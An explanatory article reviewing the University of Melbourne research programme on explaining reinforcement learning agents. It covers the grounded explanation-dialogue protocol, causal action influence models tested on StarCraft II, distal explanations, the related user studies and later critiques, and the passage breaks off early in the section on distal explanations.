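# Liz Sonenberg's work with Madumal, Miller and Vetere on explaining reinforcement learning agents through causes and dialogue

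## The research programme and the ideas it starts from

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act and giving it a numerical reward when it does well. Over many trials, the agent learns a rule for choosing actions. The rule may work very well and still puzzle users, because it specifies which action to take without giving a reason. Explainable reinforcement learning is the branch of AI research that tries to make such agents able to explain their actions to ordinary people.

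Between 2018 and 2020, Prashan Madumal, Tim Miller, Liz Sonenberg and Frank Vetere of the University of Melbourne published a model of how explanation conversations proceed and two methods for a reinforcement learning agent to answer "why?" and "why not?" questions about its actions. They tested all three with human participants. They drew on psychology for how people explain things to one another, and on philosophy and computer science for what it means for one thing to cause another.

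### The group and its funding

Sonenberg is an emeritus professor in Melbourne's School of Computing and Information Systems and a former dean of science. She retired from full-time work in 2026, according to Outside Opinion's *Prof Liz Sonenberg*. Sonenberg (2024) describes her field as human-centred AI, "especially mechanisms to support human decision making", in *Agents and Humans*, the abstract of a keynote to the main conference on autonomous agents.

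Miller led the project. In *Explainable artificial intelligence*, the University of Melbourne lists Miller as chief investigator, Sonenberg and Vetere among the staff, and Madumal as a graduate researcher. The papers were also Madumal's doctoral work. In *Explainable Agency in Intelligent Agents*, a summary of the thesis plan, Madumal (2019) thanks the other three for their "guidance and support". In *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Madumal (2020) described the conversation model and the first of the two causal methods as finished parts of the thesis. Madumal has since worked as a postdoctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute.

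Madumal, Miller and colleagues published that first causal method at the AI conference AAAI in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020). The paper acknowledges a Melbourne research scholarship and grant DP190103414 from the Australian Research Council, worth A$380,000 and running from January 2019 to the end of 2022. According to the council's *Explanation in artificial intelligence* (2018), the grant aimed to produce "validated methods for creating human-centred explanations" of AI decisions. The University of Melbourne's page *Prof Liz Sonenberg* lists the grant among her projects. The AAAI paper does not identify which of its four authors contributed which idea.

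### Evidence about explanation in place of intuition

The programme began with a criticism of the rest of the field. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) drew on Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, which blames bad software on programmers making the design decisions and designing for themselves. They expected the same problem in AI, because the people deciding what a good explanation looked like were those who understood the model best, and such people are badly placed to judge what will help someone unfamiliar with it.

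Sonenberg and her colleagues went through the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI to see how far researchers drew on the psychology of explanation. They set aside one of the 23 articles because it was itself a survey of that psychology. They scored the other 22 on whether each cited behavioural research on explanation, whether it built an algorithm on that research, and whether it tested its explanations with data from people. They judged 17 to be on topic. Eleven of these cited no such research, four cited it without building on it, and one derived its algorithm from it. They could not settle the remaining case. Only four of the 17 used data from human behavioural studies. Ten did not, and three were reviews or position papers with nothing to test.

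The survey is small, and Miller and colleagues call it illustrative. It measures what researchers cite, so it doesn't show that explanations built on intuition fail. They partly concede this, noting that one admired paper on explaining classifiers scored zero for psychology even though it used its own experiments to work out what people want. Experiments were needed to find out whether explanations modelled on human ones serve people better, and the later Melbourne papers took up that question.

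*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2019, reviews the psychology of explanation. It surveys more than 250 publications from the social sciences. The finding that most influenced the later work is that why-questions are contrastive. Somebody who asks why P happened usually wants to know why P happened instead of Q, the outcome they expected, which Miller calls the foil. Miller and colleagues had given the example of a Mr Jones who opens a window. "Because he was hot" doesn't help a person who wonders why he didn't turn on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain either action. A contrastive question can be easier to answer than a bare one because the explainer needs to give only the difference between the two cases. However, people often don't state the foil.

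People also rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and are content with one or two causes selected from a possibly endless number. They tend to prefer causes close to the event, but will trace the chain further back to reach a human action or something abnormal. Miller also found that citing probabilities works less well than citing causes. Explanation is social, in that the explainer shapes it around what they think the explainee already believes.

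"Explanation" therefore covers two processes, which Miller separates. The cognitive process is finding the causes of an event and selecting which ones to cite. The social process is conveying them to someone else until that person knows enough to understand. Miller's review gives the example of an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. When a person asks why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, the program cites the eight legs, because beetles have six. This is mostly cognitive work. The person then asks how it arrived at eight, and the program highlights the legs on the picture. When the person objects that an octopus also has eight legs, the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. To answer these follow-up questions, it has to keep track of what it has already told the person and what the person has probably inferred. Madumal planned the thesis around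 this division, with a causal model for the cognitive process and a dialogue protocol for the social one.

### What a model-free agent lacks

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical picture of a world in which something acts step by step. It has five parts, written (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
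- T gives the transitions: for each state and action, the probability of each state that could come next.
- R gives the reward for taking an action in a state.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and it shrinks rewards that lie further off.

With γ = 0.9, for instance, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3.

A policy, π, assigns an action to each state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the discounted sum of all its rewards. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent does this without knowing or explicitly learning T or R. It tries actions and adjusts its policy based on the rewards it receives. Deep reinforcement learning stores the policy in a neural network. Gajcin (2025) observes in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement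 Learning* that the opacity of these networks makes the agent's decisions hard to understand.

Making an agent's policy readable would solve only part of the problem. Suppose someone watching an agent play a strategy game asks why it did not build barracks. A proper reply compares what the agent did with what would have happened if it had built them, which depends on transitions that a model-free agent never learned. Madumal and colleagues argue more generally that a policy is not enough to answer "why not?" because the question concerns a possible world that did not happen. Some model-free methods do estimate the total reward to expect from each action, so an agent could answer that building barracks had a lower estimated reward. But this only restates the choice, and the user still does not know what barracks would have changed in the game.

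The gap matters because earlier research by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, which the Melbourne group cites, found that people most wanted "why" and "why not" explanations. Learning the full transitions would fill the gap, but that is itself a hard problem in a large environment. Madumal and colleagues instead used an approximate causal model that was good enough to explain particular actions but not meant for planning them.

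### Structural causal models and the coffee robot

They based the form of that model on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's structural causal model, which describes a situation using variables. Factors outside the model determine the values of the exogenous variables, and equations inside it determine the values of the endogenous ones. Formally, a model is a pair M = (S, F). The signature S = (U, V, R) lists the exogenous variables U, the endogenous variables V and the range R of values each can take, while F contains one equation for every variable in V. (S and R are unrelated to the states and rewards above.) A choice of values for the exogenous variables is called a context. Given a context, the equations determine the values of all the endogenous variables.

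*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the last of the group's three papers, illustrates this with a robot that fetches coffee. Six binary variables describe its world: whether the robot is in the right location (L), whether it is wet (W), whether it has an umbrella (Umb), whether it is raining (Rn), whether the robot has coffee (C) and whether the user has coffee (Usr). The robot can go somewhere, buy coffee, get an umbrella or deliver the coffee. Its actions can influence every variable except the rain, so Rn is exogenous and the other five are endogenous. For simplicity, the example has only one equation, for Usr. It appears in the paper as C + L, which means that Usr is 1 when C and L are both 1, and 0 otherwise.

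Suppose the user has coffee and we want to know why. If we set C to 0, leave the rest as it was and recalculate the equation, Usr drops to 0. The same happens if we change only L to 0. Changing Rn doesn't affect Usr, so the rain is not part of the cause. Each trial tests a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, and the definition of an actual cause depends on counterfactuals. In Miller's informal version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, a set of facts is an actual cause of an event if the facts and the event both hold, the event would not have occurred had those facts been different, and the set contains nothing superfluous.

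*Distal Explanations* gives the pair (C = 1, L = 1) as the actual cause. On a strict reading of the last condition, each fact is a cause by itself, because changing either one would leave the user without coffee. The pair is then what Miller calls a sufficient cause. Either way, the full answer includes both facts. The explanation may be shorter, though, because the group defines an explanation as the causes the explainee does not already know. A user who can see the robot at the desk needs to be told only that it has coffee.

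The same equation also works for "why not?" questions. If the robot has coffee but the user does not, the user would have coffee if L were 1 instead of 0, so the answer is that the robot is in the wrong place. The equation doesn't include the robot's actions. The group's first causal method, the action influence model, adds them by tying each causal link to an action.

Philosophers dispute how much counterfactuals explain. A newer University of Melbourne project, *An Interventionist Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which Sonenberg's profile lists for 2026, starts from the criticism that explanations of how an outcome would change with different inputs fail to give causal understanding. This criticism probably applies most to methods that only vary a system's inputs and observe its outputs. A structural causal model does specify how one variable depends on another, though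 its explanations can be no more accurate than its equations.

### Measuring whether an explanation worked

People may not understand an explanation even when it is correct, so the group needed a way to test what they had understood. It used two kinds of measure from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018).

In task prediction, participants watch an agent and read explanations of what it does, then watch a new clip and say what the agent will do next. They have to work this out from their own picture of how the agent works, which psychologists call a mental model, so better predictions suggest a better model. The inference is indirect, because a person may guess the next move correctly without knowing the reason for it. An attentive viewer could also learn the agent's habits from the clips alone, so a comparison group that sees clips without explanations is essential.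 Madumal and colleagues state that they assume no other source affected the mental model. They also test their causal models on the same task, because they hold that a model that cannot predict the agent is no use to a person trying to understand it.

The other measure is a set of rating scales, on which participants give marks from 1 to 5. On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale they rate qualities such as whether an explanation has enough detail and seems complete, and on a companion scale they rate their trust in the system. Hoffman and colleagues drafted nine statements for the satisfaction scale and asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers which were essential. They dropped one, about irrelevant details, that many found confusing. Answers to the items agree well with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of consistency, was 0.86). The evidence that the scale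 distinguishes good explanations from bad ones is weaker and comes from eight volunteers. They gave good explanations an average total of 42.75 and deliberately poor ones 30.00, a large difference but only a marginally significant one. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) is a later journal version of the whole set of measures. Researchers have continued to use the satisfaction scale, and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) describes a study that used the eight-item version.

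A high score on this scale does not prove understanding. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how far users *feel* they understand, and they treat the step from a satisfying explanation to a good mental model as a hypothesis, with separate methods for testing the mental model. Miller and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people disproportionately favoured simple explanations over more likely ones, so a neat explanation that is wrong could score well. Ratings of trust have the same weakness. *Distal Explanations* raises it about an earlier study of human-robot teams, in which participants reported their own trust and it was unclear whether any gain came from understanding the system. Researchers have not yet agreed on standard measures. Stumpf, Teso and Daly still list standardized metrics among the field's needs in *Explainability in Focus*, their report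 on a 2025 seminar. In the Melbourne experiments, participants' predictions are better evidence of what they understood than their ratings, which show what they thought of the explanations.

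## A protocol for explanation as conversation

The Melbourne group first worked on the social side of explanation. They wanted to know who speaks first when people explain things to each other, what can follow a question, and how the exchange ends. Philosophers had already proposed models of explanation dialogue, but the group considered them idealised and mostly untested against real conversations.

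*Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2018) presents a draft model based on transcripts. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) develops the draft into a formal protocol and reports a trial with people playing a computer game.

### Deriving the model from transcripts

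They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers start without a hypothesis, label small pieces of their data, group related labels and build a theory from the groups. They divided their data, 20 transcripts, into 398 explanation dialogues. A dialogue ended when somebody asked a question on a new topic.

| Source | Who questions whom | Dialogues | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press interviews | One journalist, different people | 88 | 2 |
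| Press interviews with Malcolm Turnbull, then Australia's prime minister | Different journalists, one person | 30 | 3 |
| Chat logs from the 2016 Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | People, a chatbot | 68 | 4 |
| Chat log of Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s | A chatbot, a person | 17 | 1 |
| "Ask me anything" sessions on Reddit | Many people, many people | 50 | 5 |
| US Supreme Court transcripts | Several people, one person | 145 | 5 |

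The labels covered different kinds of question, as well as explanations, acknowledgements, arguments and counter-arguments. "What" questions were the most common kind, though this label also included questions beginning with words like "where", "which" or "is". In every source except Reddit, dialogues most often ended with an explanation. The next most common ending was the explainer acknowledging the explainee's acknowledgement. The transcripts did not record nods, so some dialogues that seem to end abruptly may have ended with one.

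People argued with each other in every setting except Reddit, but hardly ever with chatbots. They also gave some background to their questions when asking other people, but almost never when asking a chatbot. Madumal and colleagues suspected that people expected chatbots not to understand the background. Chatbot explainers asked more questions back than human explainers did, because the contest entries repeatedly asked about something unrelated, which hid their weaknesses.

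The choice of sources probably explains part of this pattern. More than a third of the dialogues come from the Supreme Court, where a judge often questions a lawyer to test a position rather than to learn something. Political interviews are similar. Argument may be less common when a user wants to know what a program is doing. The chatbots were also very weak by today's standards, so their logs are a poor guide to whether people argue with current assistants. The 2019 paper doesn't report whether different coders would have labelled the transcripts the same way.

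### The moves and the rules

An explanation dialogue in the protocol begins when the explainee asks a question or the explainer offers an explanation unprompted. After a question, the explainer either explains or asks a clarifying question. After an explanation, the explainee can affirm it, ask a follow-up question or dispute it. The explainer can acknowledge an affirmation, and answers a follow-up question with a further explanation. They can repeat this loop many times, as long as they stay on the original question.

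When the explainee disputes something, an argument opens inside the explanation. The explainer can agree with the objection, counter it or explain further. When the argument closes, the two parties return to the explanation or end the dialogue. One explanation can contain several arguments.

The group formalized the protocol using the agent dialogue framework of Peter McBurney and Simon Parsons, which treats a conversation as a game with rules. The first rules list the permitted moves. In an explanation dialogue, the moves are to explain, affirm, explain further and return a question. In an argument dialogue, they are to affirm the argument, counter it and explain further. Separate control moves open and close each kind of dialogue. The combination rules set which moves may follow which, and the group took these from the arrows in its diagram. The termination rules set where a dialogue may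 stop. An explanation dialogue can end after an explanation or an affirmation, and an argument dialogue can end after the explainer has agreed or countered.

The framework also allows for commitments, which are rules for when a player counts as standing behind a claim. Madumal and colleagues left these undefined because they could not observe them in the transcripts. They also left the subject matter to whoever applies the protocol. As a result, the protocol governs only the order of moves, and an explainer could contradict its previous explanation without breaking the rules. Miller's imaginary program for sorting arthropods had to keep track of what it had told the person, and commitments would have been a natural place to store that.

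The 2019 paper uses an example from Ticket to Ride, a game in which players compete to build railway routes between cities. With two players, only one can claim each route, so it helps to know where the opponent is heading. A software agent advises one player about this.

The agent begins by explaining, unprompted, that the opponent is looking at the route from Duluth to Omaha and will try to extend it to Kansas City (Begin_Explanation). The player asks if the opponent is going to Pittsburgh (return_question). The agent replies that the opponent will try to extend a path from Pittsburgh through Atlanta to Houston, and has looked at that path repeatedly (further_explain). The player disagrees and says the opponent is going to El Paso (Begin_Argument). The agent agrees and adds that the opponent is now looking at El Paso and will try to get there from Little Rock through Dallas (affirm_argument).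 This ends both the argument and the dialogue (End_Argument).

The agent switched from Houston to El Paso in a single move. The exchange fits the protocol whether the agent had new information about the opponent's gaze or simply gave way to the player.

### What Walton's model adds

The group compared its protocol with a model by the philosopher Douglas Walton and Floris Bex. That model has ten components and also moves between explanation and argument. Its main addition is an examination, a further dialogue to check whether the explainee has understood. Madumal and colleagues did not find this stage in their transcripts and left it out. The closest equivalent in their protocol is the explainee's affirmation. They argue that their model captures subtleties of real conversation that an idealised one misses, including how people return for more explanation.

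However, *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* concedes that recordings of oral examinations or lessons would probably have given a different result. It lists the model's inability to judge whether an explanation worked as a key limitation. This seems to understate the problem for a protocol meant for machines that explain themselves, since their users are often learning something unfamiliar, as pupils are.

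### The test with a hidden human

Fourteen people from one university, aged 23 to 31, played Ticket to Ride in a laboratory. An eye tracker followed the opponent's gaze, and an intent-recognition algorithm used the gaze data and the opponent's moves to predict which routes the opponent would build. The player saw the opponent's gaze as a heat map on the game screen and could chat with the agent at any time.

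In what researchers call a Wizard of Oz study, a person in an observation room worded the agent's messages without the players knowing. This let the group collect natural conversation without being limited by the language software of the time. The hidden person gave a prediction and then a reason for it, such as where the opponent had been looking or what they had already built. When there was no answer to give, the player got a standard reply saying so.

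The games lasted about 20 minutes on average and produced 101 dialogues, of which 96 fitted the protocol. In the other five, a new move began before the previous one had ended. One player, for example, affirmed an explanation, asked a follow-up question and then started an argument without waiting for the answer. Madumal and colleagues proposed fixing this by letting moves run in parallel.

The 95% fit is limited evidence for the protocol because the hidden human followed it, so half of each conversation conformed by design. The hidden human was also supposed to end the dialogue if a player made a move outside the rules, which limited how far a conversation could stray. The group didn't score the same conversations against Walton's model or any other. Their protocol allows an explainee to affirm, question or dispute an explanation, which covers most of what anyone would do. The study shows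 that people can talk to an apparent agent in this pattern without much trouble, but it didn't measure whether they understood the agent any better afterward.

The agent was also quite different from those in the group's later papers. It did not use reinforcement learning, and it explained its predictions about another person's plans, so nobody had reason to ask why it had acted as it did.

In the 2019 thesis plan, which paired the protocol with a causal model, Madumal promised to extend the protocol to handle parallel dialogues and to test that version in other domains. The remaining plans in Madumal's 2020 summary all concern causal models, and the summary doesn't describe an agent that gives causal explanations through the protocol. In the 120-person experiment on the first causal method, participants used a menu of questions instead of the protocol.

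### Whether conversation explains better

The group argued that people can get richer and more satisfactory explanations by asking repeated questions than from a single statement. Other researchers have since tested this idea, mainly on systems that classify or predict, with conflicting results. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) reports an online experiment in which people understood a model better after a dialogue than after a static explanation.

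Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, found the same in a study of 60 people. Participants saw explanations of how three image classifiers reached their decisions, and had to pick the most accurate classifier from the explanations alone. A third of them then spent 15 minutes rereading an explanation. The others discussed it with either an ordinary language model or one the researchers had trained for the purpose. When everyone repeated the task, accuracy had risen by an average of 21 percentage points with the specially trained model, 8 with the ordinary one and 2 with rereading. The study used four types of explanation, so each combination of explanation type and group had only five people.

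The chat groups also received information that the rereading group did not. About a quarter of the chat groups' questions covered basics, such as what a deep learning model is. The gain may have come from this extra information rather than the conversation itself.

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, came closer to separating the two. Their 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals with help from a deliberately flawed model and charts explaining its predictions. One group could question a language-model assistant, while the other had a fixed page of questions and answers covering the topics the assistant was designed to handle. The researchers then took the help away and tested what people had learned. The chat group answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly and scored 34% on finding its errors, compared with 47%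 and 31% for the other group. Neither difference was significant, nor was the difference in the accuracy of their predictions. The results are preliminary, the sample was small, and participants made only modest use of the help, so a benefit from conversation remains possible.

In the largest of these studies, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge loan applications with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some got explanations from a dashboard, others from a chat interface with set options, and others from an assistant running on GPT-4. According to the abstract, the chat interface led to better understanding, but the hypothesis test showed no significant difference between it and the dashboard. The dashboard was also interactive, so this comparison did not test chat against a one-shot explanation.

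Among the groups given explanations, people who used the GPT-4 assistant were the worst at identifying which facts had most influenced the AI. They also deferred to the AI more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rate at which people kept a correct first decision when the AI wrongly disagreed was 0.57 without explanations, 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the GPT-4 assistant.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and the quality of the conversation matters. In *SimXAI* (2026), participants gave 227 correct answers with a new conversational system and 138 with an older one. But more fluent conversation may not fix the problem He and colleagues suspect, that explanations make people think they understand more than they do. Such people would readily affirm an explanation, and in the Melbourne protocol that affirmation is the only sign that it has worked. Walton's examination stage would at least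 give the explainer a chance to find out whether they had understood.

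## Action influence models: answering "why?" and "why not?" from a causal graph

Madumal and colleagues built the action influence model by adding a set of actions, A, to the signature of a structural causal model, making it (U, V, R, A). A variable can have several equations, one for each action that influences it, and F_X.A gives the effect of action A on variable X. Each arrow on the graph is labelled with an action and applies only when the agent takes that action. Variables with no outgoing arrows represent reward.

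To explain a particular moment, the method reads the value of every variable from the current state. The graph omits outside factors because they aren't needed to determine these values.

### The StarCraft II graph

The main example is StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train armies and try to destroy each other. Barracks produce soldiers, and supply depots raise the limit on how many units a player can have. The group simplified the game to four actions and nine variables.

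| Action | Variables the effect depends on | Variables the action changes |
|---|---|---|
| Build supply depot | Workers | Supply depots |
| Build barracks | Workers | Barracks |
| Train offensive unit | Supply depots, barracks | Number of ally units |
| Attack | Number, health and location of ally units; enemy location | Destroyed units, destroyed buildings |

The equation for the number of ally units, for example, takes depots and barracks as inputs and applies only when the agent trains a unit. Destroyed units and destroyed buildings are the end nodes, so they represent the reward.

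### Answering "why?"

If someone asks why the agent built a supply depot, the method starts from the number of depots, the variable that the action changes directly, and follows the arrows to the end of the graph. Depots lead to ally units, which lead to destroyed units and destroyed buildings. This causal chain, with the current value of each variable, is the complete explanation.

In a larger graph, the full chain could overwhelm the person receiving the explanation, so the group defined a minimally complete explanation, which keeps the first and last links and drops the rest. If an action changed A, and A led through B, C and D to a reward E, the explanation would mention A, D and E. It includes A because A gives the immediate reason for the action. It includes the end of the chain because the psychologists John McClure and Denis Hilton found that goals matter most when people explain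 actions. A reward is only a number, so the variables just before it are needed to describe the goal in terms a person can follow.

This rule removes nothing in the StarCraft II graph, because the chain from depots has only two links and no other action has a longer one. The human study of this graph therefore could not show whether shortening a chain helps. The method also uses no information about the explainee, so everyone who asks the same question at the same moment gets the same answer. This falls short of the group's own definition of an explanation as the causes the explainee does not already know.

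### Answering "why not?"

The method answers a "why not?" question by comparing two situations. In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 ally units, and has destroyed 10 units and 7 buildings. It builds a supply depot, and the user asks why it did not build barracks.

The method uses the learned equations to simulate the best conditions for choosing barracks, which here means 3 depots with every other value unchanged. It then compares the causal chains of the two actions and keeps only the difference, which is the number of depots (1 in the actual situation, 3 in the simulated one). It adds the goal and puts the result into a sentence template. The user reads that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

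The calculation is contrastive, but the sentence leaves out much of the contrast. It includes neither number and omits what barracks would have done, so it could equally well answer "why did you build a depot?" The user does not learn that the agent would have chosen barracks if it had 3 depots, which is probably the most useful result of the calculation.

The example is also looser than the formal definition, which recalculates only the variables downstream of the rejected action. Depots are not downstream of barracks in this graph, so under the formal definition the number of depots would have stayed at 1 and the contrast would not have appeared.

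### Where the equations come from

People draw the arrows, and the system learns the equations from the agent's experience. During training, it records the state, action, reward and next state at each step. It then uses randomly chosen records to fit regressions, formulas that predict one variable from others. Each record updates only the equations for the action the agent took. For instance, a record of the agent building a depot updates only the equation that predicts depots from workers.

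Madumal and colleagues argue that specifying the direction of each causal link by hand is much easier than learning how the whole environment works, and that people can test the directions they chose against the data.

To check the equations, the group used them to predict the agent's next action. Each equation predicts the next value of its variable. The program finds the equation whose prediction differs most from the variable's current value, and selects the action attached to it. The group reasoned that an agent with a good policy will take the action that most improves its position. They call this an approximation. It does not use the agent's policy, a gap that their next method addresses.

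They tried three kinds of regression on StarCraft II and five standard test environments.

| Environment | Variables | Actions | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 9 | 4 | 94.7% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 83.8% | 81.6% | 86.0% |
| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.6% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 | 68.4% | 63.7% | 72.1% |
| Taxi | 4 | 6 | 68.2% | 74.2% | 67.9% |
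| BipedalWalker | 14 | 4 | 56.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% |

Linear regression was usually adequate. In StarCraft II it was more accurate than the neural network and took 0.14 seconds to train instead of 3.33. The method did worst on BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot. The robot's actions are continuous, and an action influence model needs a finite list of actions.

These figures are hard to judge because the paper gives no simple baseline, such as always predicting the agent's most frequent action. If the StarCraft II agent took one action most of the time, 94.7% would be less impressive than it looks.

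### The experiment with 120 people

The researchers recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and divided them into four groups of 30. One group watched the agent play without any explanations. Another received relevant-variable explanations, an older kind based on work by Khan, Poupart and Black, from which participants learned only that an action was likely to increase some variable. The third group received explanations from the action influence model, and the fourth received explanations from a more detailed version of the graph that also included low-level actions.

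After learning to recognise the agent's actions, participants watched five 15-second clips. Those who received explanations could choose "why" or "why not" and an action from a menu, as many times as they liked. They then saw a prepared text and the relevant part of the graph. Finally, all participants watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. Four predictions could be made from a causal chain they had already seen, with different values, and the other four required combining chains. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned nothing.

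| Explanations | Mean score out of 16 | p-value for the difference from the causal group |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | – |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 0.735 |
| Relevant-variable | 8.97 | 0.034 |
| None | 8.53 | 0.006 |

A participant who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8, so the people without explanations did little better than that. But few participants chose that answer, and the results barely changed when the researchers rescored it as zero. With that scoring, the causal group got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, compared with 4.5 for the relevant-variable group and 4.2 for the group without explanations.

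The benefit was modest and its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 3.8 points for the causal group's lead over the relevant-variable group. Only one of the two causal versions produced this positive result. The detailed version did not do significantly better than relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.316) or no explanations (p = 0.097). The causal explanations also contained more information than the relevant-variable ones, since they named the agent's goal as well as the variable it was trying to increase. Naming the goal may have been enough to help people predict the next move, even without a causal chain.

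Participants in the causal group who asked more questions did not score detectably higher (p = 0.33), although 30 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Experience with StarCraft II made no detectable difference either.

Participants rated causal explanations higher than relevant-variable explanations on five-point scales, by 0.87 for completeness, 1.01 for sufficient detail and 0.74 for satisfaction. These differences were significant, but the 0.40 difference on "understand" was not (p = 0.316). Participants who received causal explanations predicted the agent's behaviour better, but they did not clearly feel that they understood it better.

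The causal group gave significantly higher ratings than the group without explanations on only one of the four scales, sufficient detail. The relevant-variable group gave lower average ratings than the group without explanations on all four. The causal method's lead over relevant-variable explanations is therefore partly due to the low ratings those explanations received.

The paper's abstract says that causal explanations "perform better on these measures", which include trust, but the results do not support this for trust. The group found no significant difference in whether participants felt confident in the agent or considered it predictable, reliable or safe. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy StarCraft II player. If the agent was untrustworthy, good explanations should not have raised trust.

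### Who draws the graph

Madumal and colleagues say that a weakness of their method is that the causal graph must be supplied beforehand. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and also identified the hand-crafted causal model as the method's shortcoming. The regressions can adjust the strength of a link, but they cannot add one the designer left out. An explanation may therefore reflect the designer's beliefs about the game.

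Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, removed this step by learning the graph from data. Their program draws an arrow from a variable at one time step to a variable at the next only if the two remain statistically related after accounting for all the other variables. A neural network then estimates how much each link matters under a given action, and the program discards the weak links, leaving an action influence model for that action. The network can take any numerical value as an action, so the method also works with continuous actions.

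The researchers tested it in an artificial environment they had filled with misleading correlations. It recovered the true causal links with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% for using the neural network without first looking for causal links.

They also applied it to a small StarCraft II game in which the agent must produce as many marines, a type of soldier, as it can in 15 minutes. The learned graph contained two reasons for building supply depots. A player needs a depot before building barracks, and more depots allow more marines. The Melbourne group's hand-drawn graph has no arrow from depots to barracks, so an explanation based on it could not have included the first reason.

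The learned graph had its own gap, a missing link from workers to money, even though more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent having built too few workers during training for the connection to appear in the data. Anyone who knew the game would have included that link, but its absence may be informative for a user who wants to understand the agent, since it points to something the agent never properly explored.

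People still had to choose the variables. The game's interface supplies hundreds, and the researchers reduced them to six because the search for causal links could not handle so many. They did not test their explanations on people, so it is unknown whether learned graphs help users as much as the hand-drawn one did.

### Games with many units

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, object to attaching links to actions. In a strategy game, each type of unit can do only certain things. A link from attacking units to the enemy's base will be present whenever those units attack the base, which anyone watching can already see. Zhang and colleagues argue that viewers learn little more from such links than from watching the game, and learn nothing about strategy from them.

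The Melbourne experiment is some evidence against this. Its graph consists of links of this kind, yet people who saw them predicted the agent better than people who only watched it. But those participants had little experience of StarCraft II, rating their experience 2.02 out of 5 on average, and experts might have found the same links obvious. The objection is also stronger when many units act at once, because a change in the game then doesn't come from a single action.

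CausalXRL leaves actions out of its strategic graphs and looks for effects between quantities, such as the number of barracks one side has and the number of heavy units on the other. For each pair, it estimates how changing one would affect the other with the remaining quantities held fixed, and it keeps the link if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign. In one example from MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game for research, the graph linked the agent's barracks to its ranged units, and its ranged units to a fall in enemy heavy units. This suggested a plan, which the agent then carried out.

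Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method, CausalXRL, with action influence models because they said the two explain different things. That is reasonable for MicroRTS but less so for CartPole and LunarLander, where a single agent takes one action at a time. CausalXRL predicted the agent's action correctly 91.4% of the time in CartPole and 88.7% in LunarLander, compared with 86.0% and 72.1% at best for action influence models. This comparison is rough because each team trained its own agents. An ordinary decision tree did better than CausalXRL in CartPole, at 94.1%.

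Eight experienced strategy-game players tried the system. With its causal graphs, they answered 8 of 8 prediction questions correctly. Without them, they answered 4 of 8, although they could look back at earlier moments in the game and see scores for how much each feature mattered. They mostly rated the explanations above 4 out of 5. One player was confused by a pair of units that each seemed to reduce the other, until the experimenter explained that this was a trade-off in what to build. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and it is too small to establish how much the graphs help. Their method still relies on experts to name the quantities that go into the graph.

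The Melbourne paper included a user study and compared its explanations with those of another method. Of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières counted, only 55 included a user study, and only 55 made such a comparison.

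## Distal explanations: adding the action that comes next

The equations in an action influence model describe the game, not the agent. They can show why building barracks would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose to build them. If an agent with a poor policy built barracks for no good reason, the model would still produce a sensible explanation. In *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), Madumal, Miller and colleagues raised this objection to their own method and proposed a new one. They later revised the paper and retitled it *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The bibliography dblp lists it only as a preprint, and it does not seem to have appeared in a journal or at a conference.

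### How people explain an agent

The group also had evidence that its explanations left out something people often mention. Thirty people watched reinforcement learning agents play StarCraft II, with causal explanations, relevant-variable explanations or none. They then watched new clips and each wrote eight explanations of their own for what the agent was doing, 240 in total.

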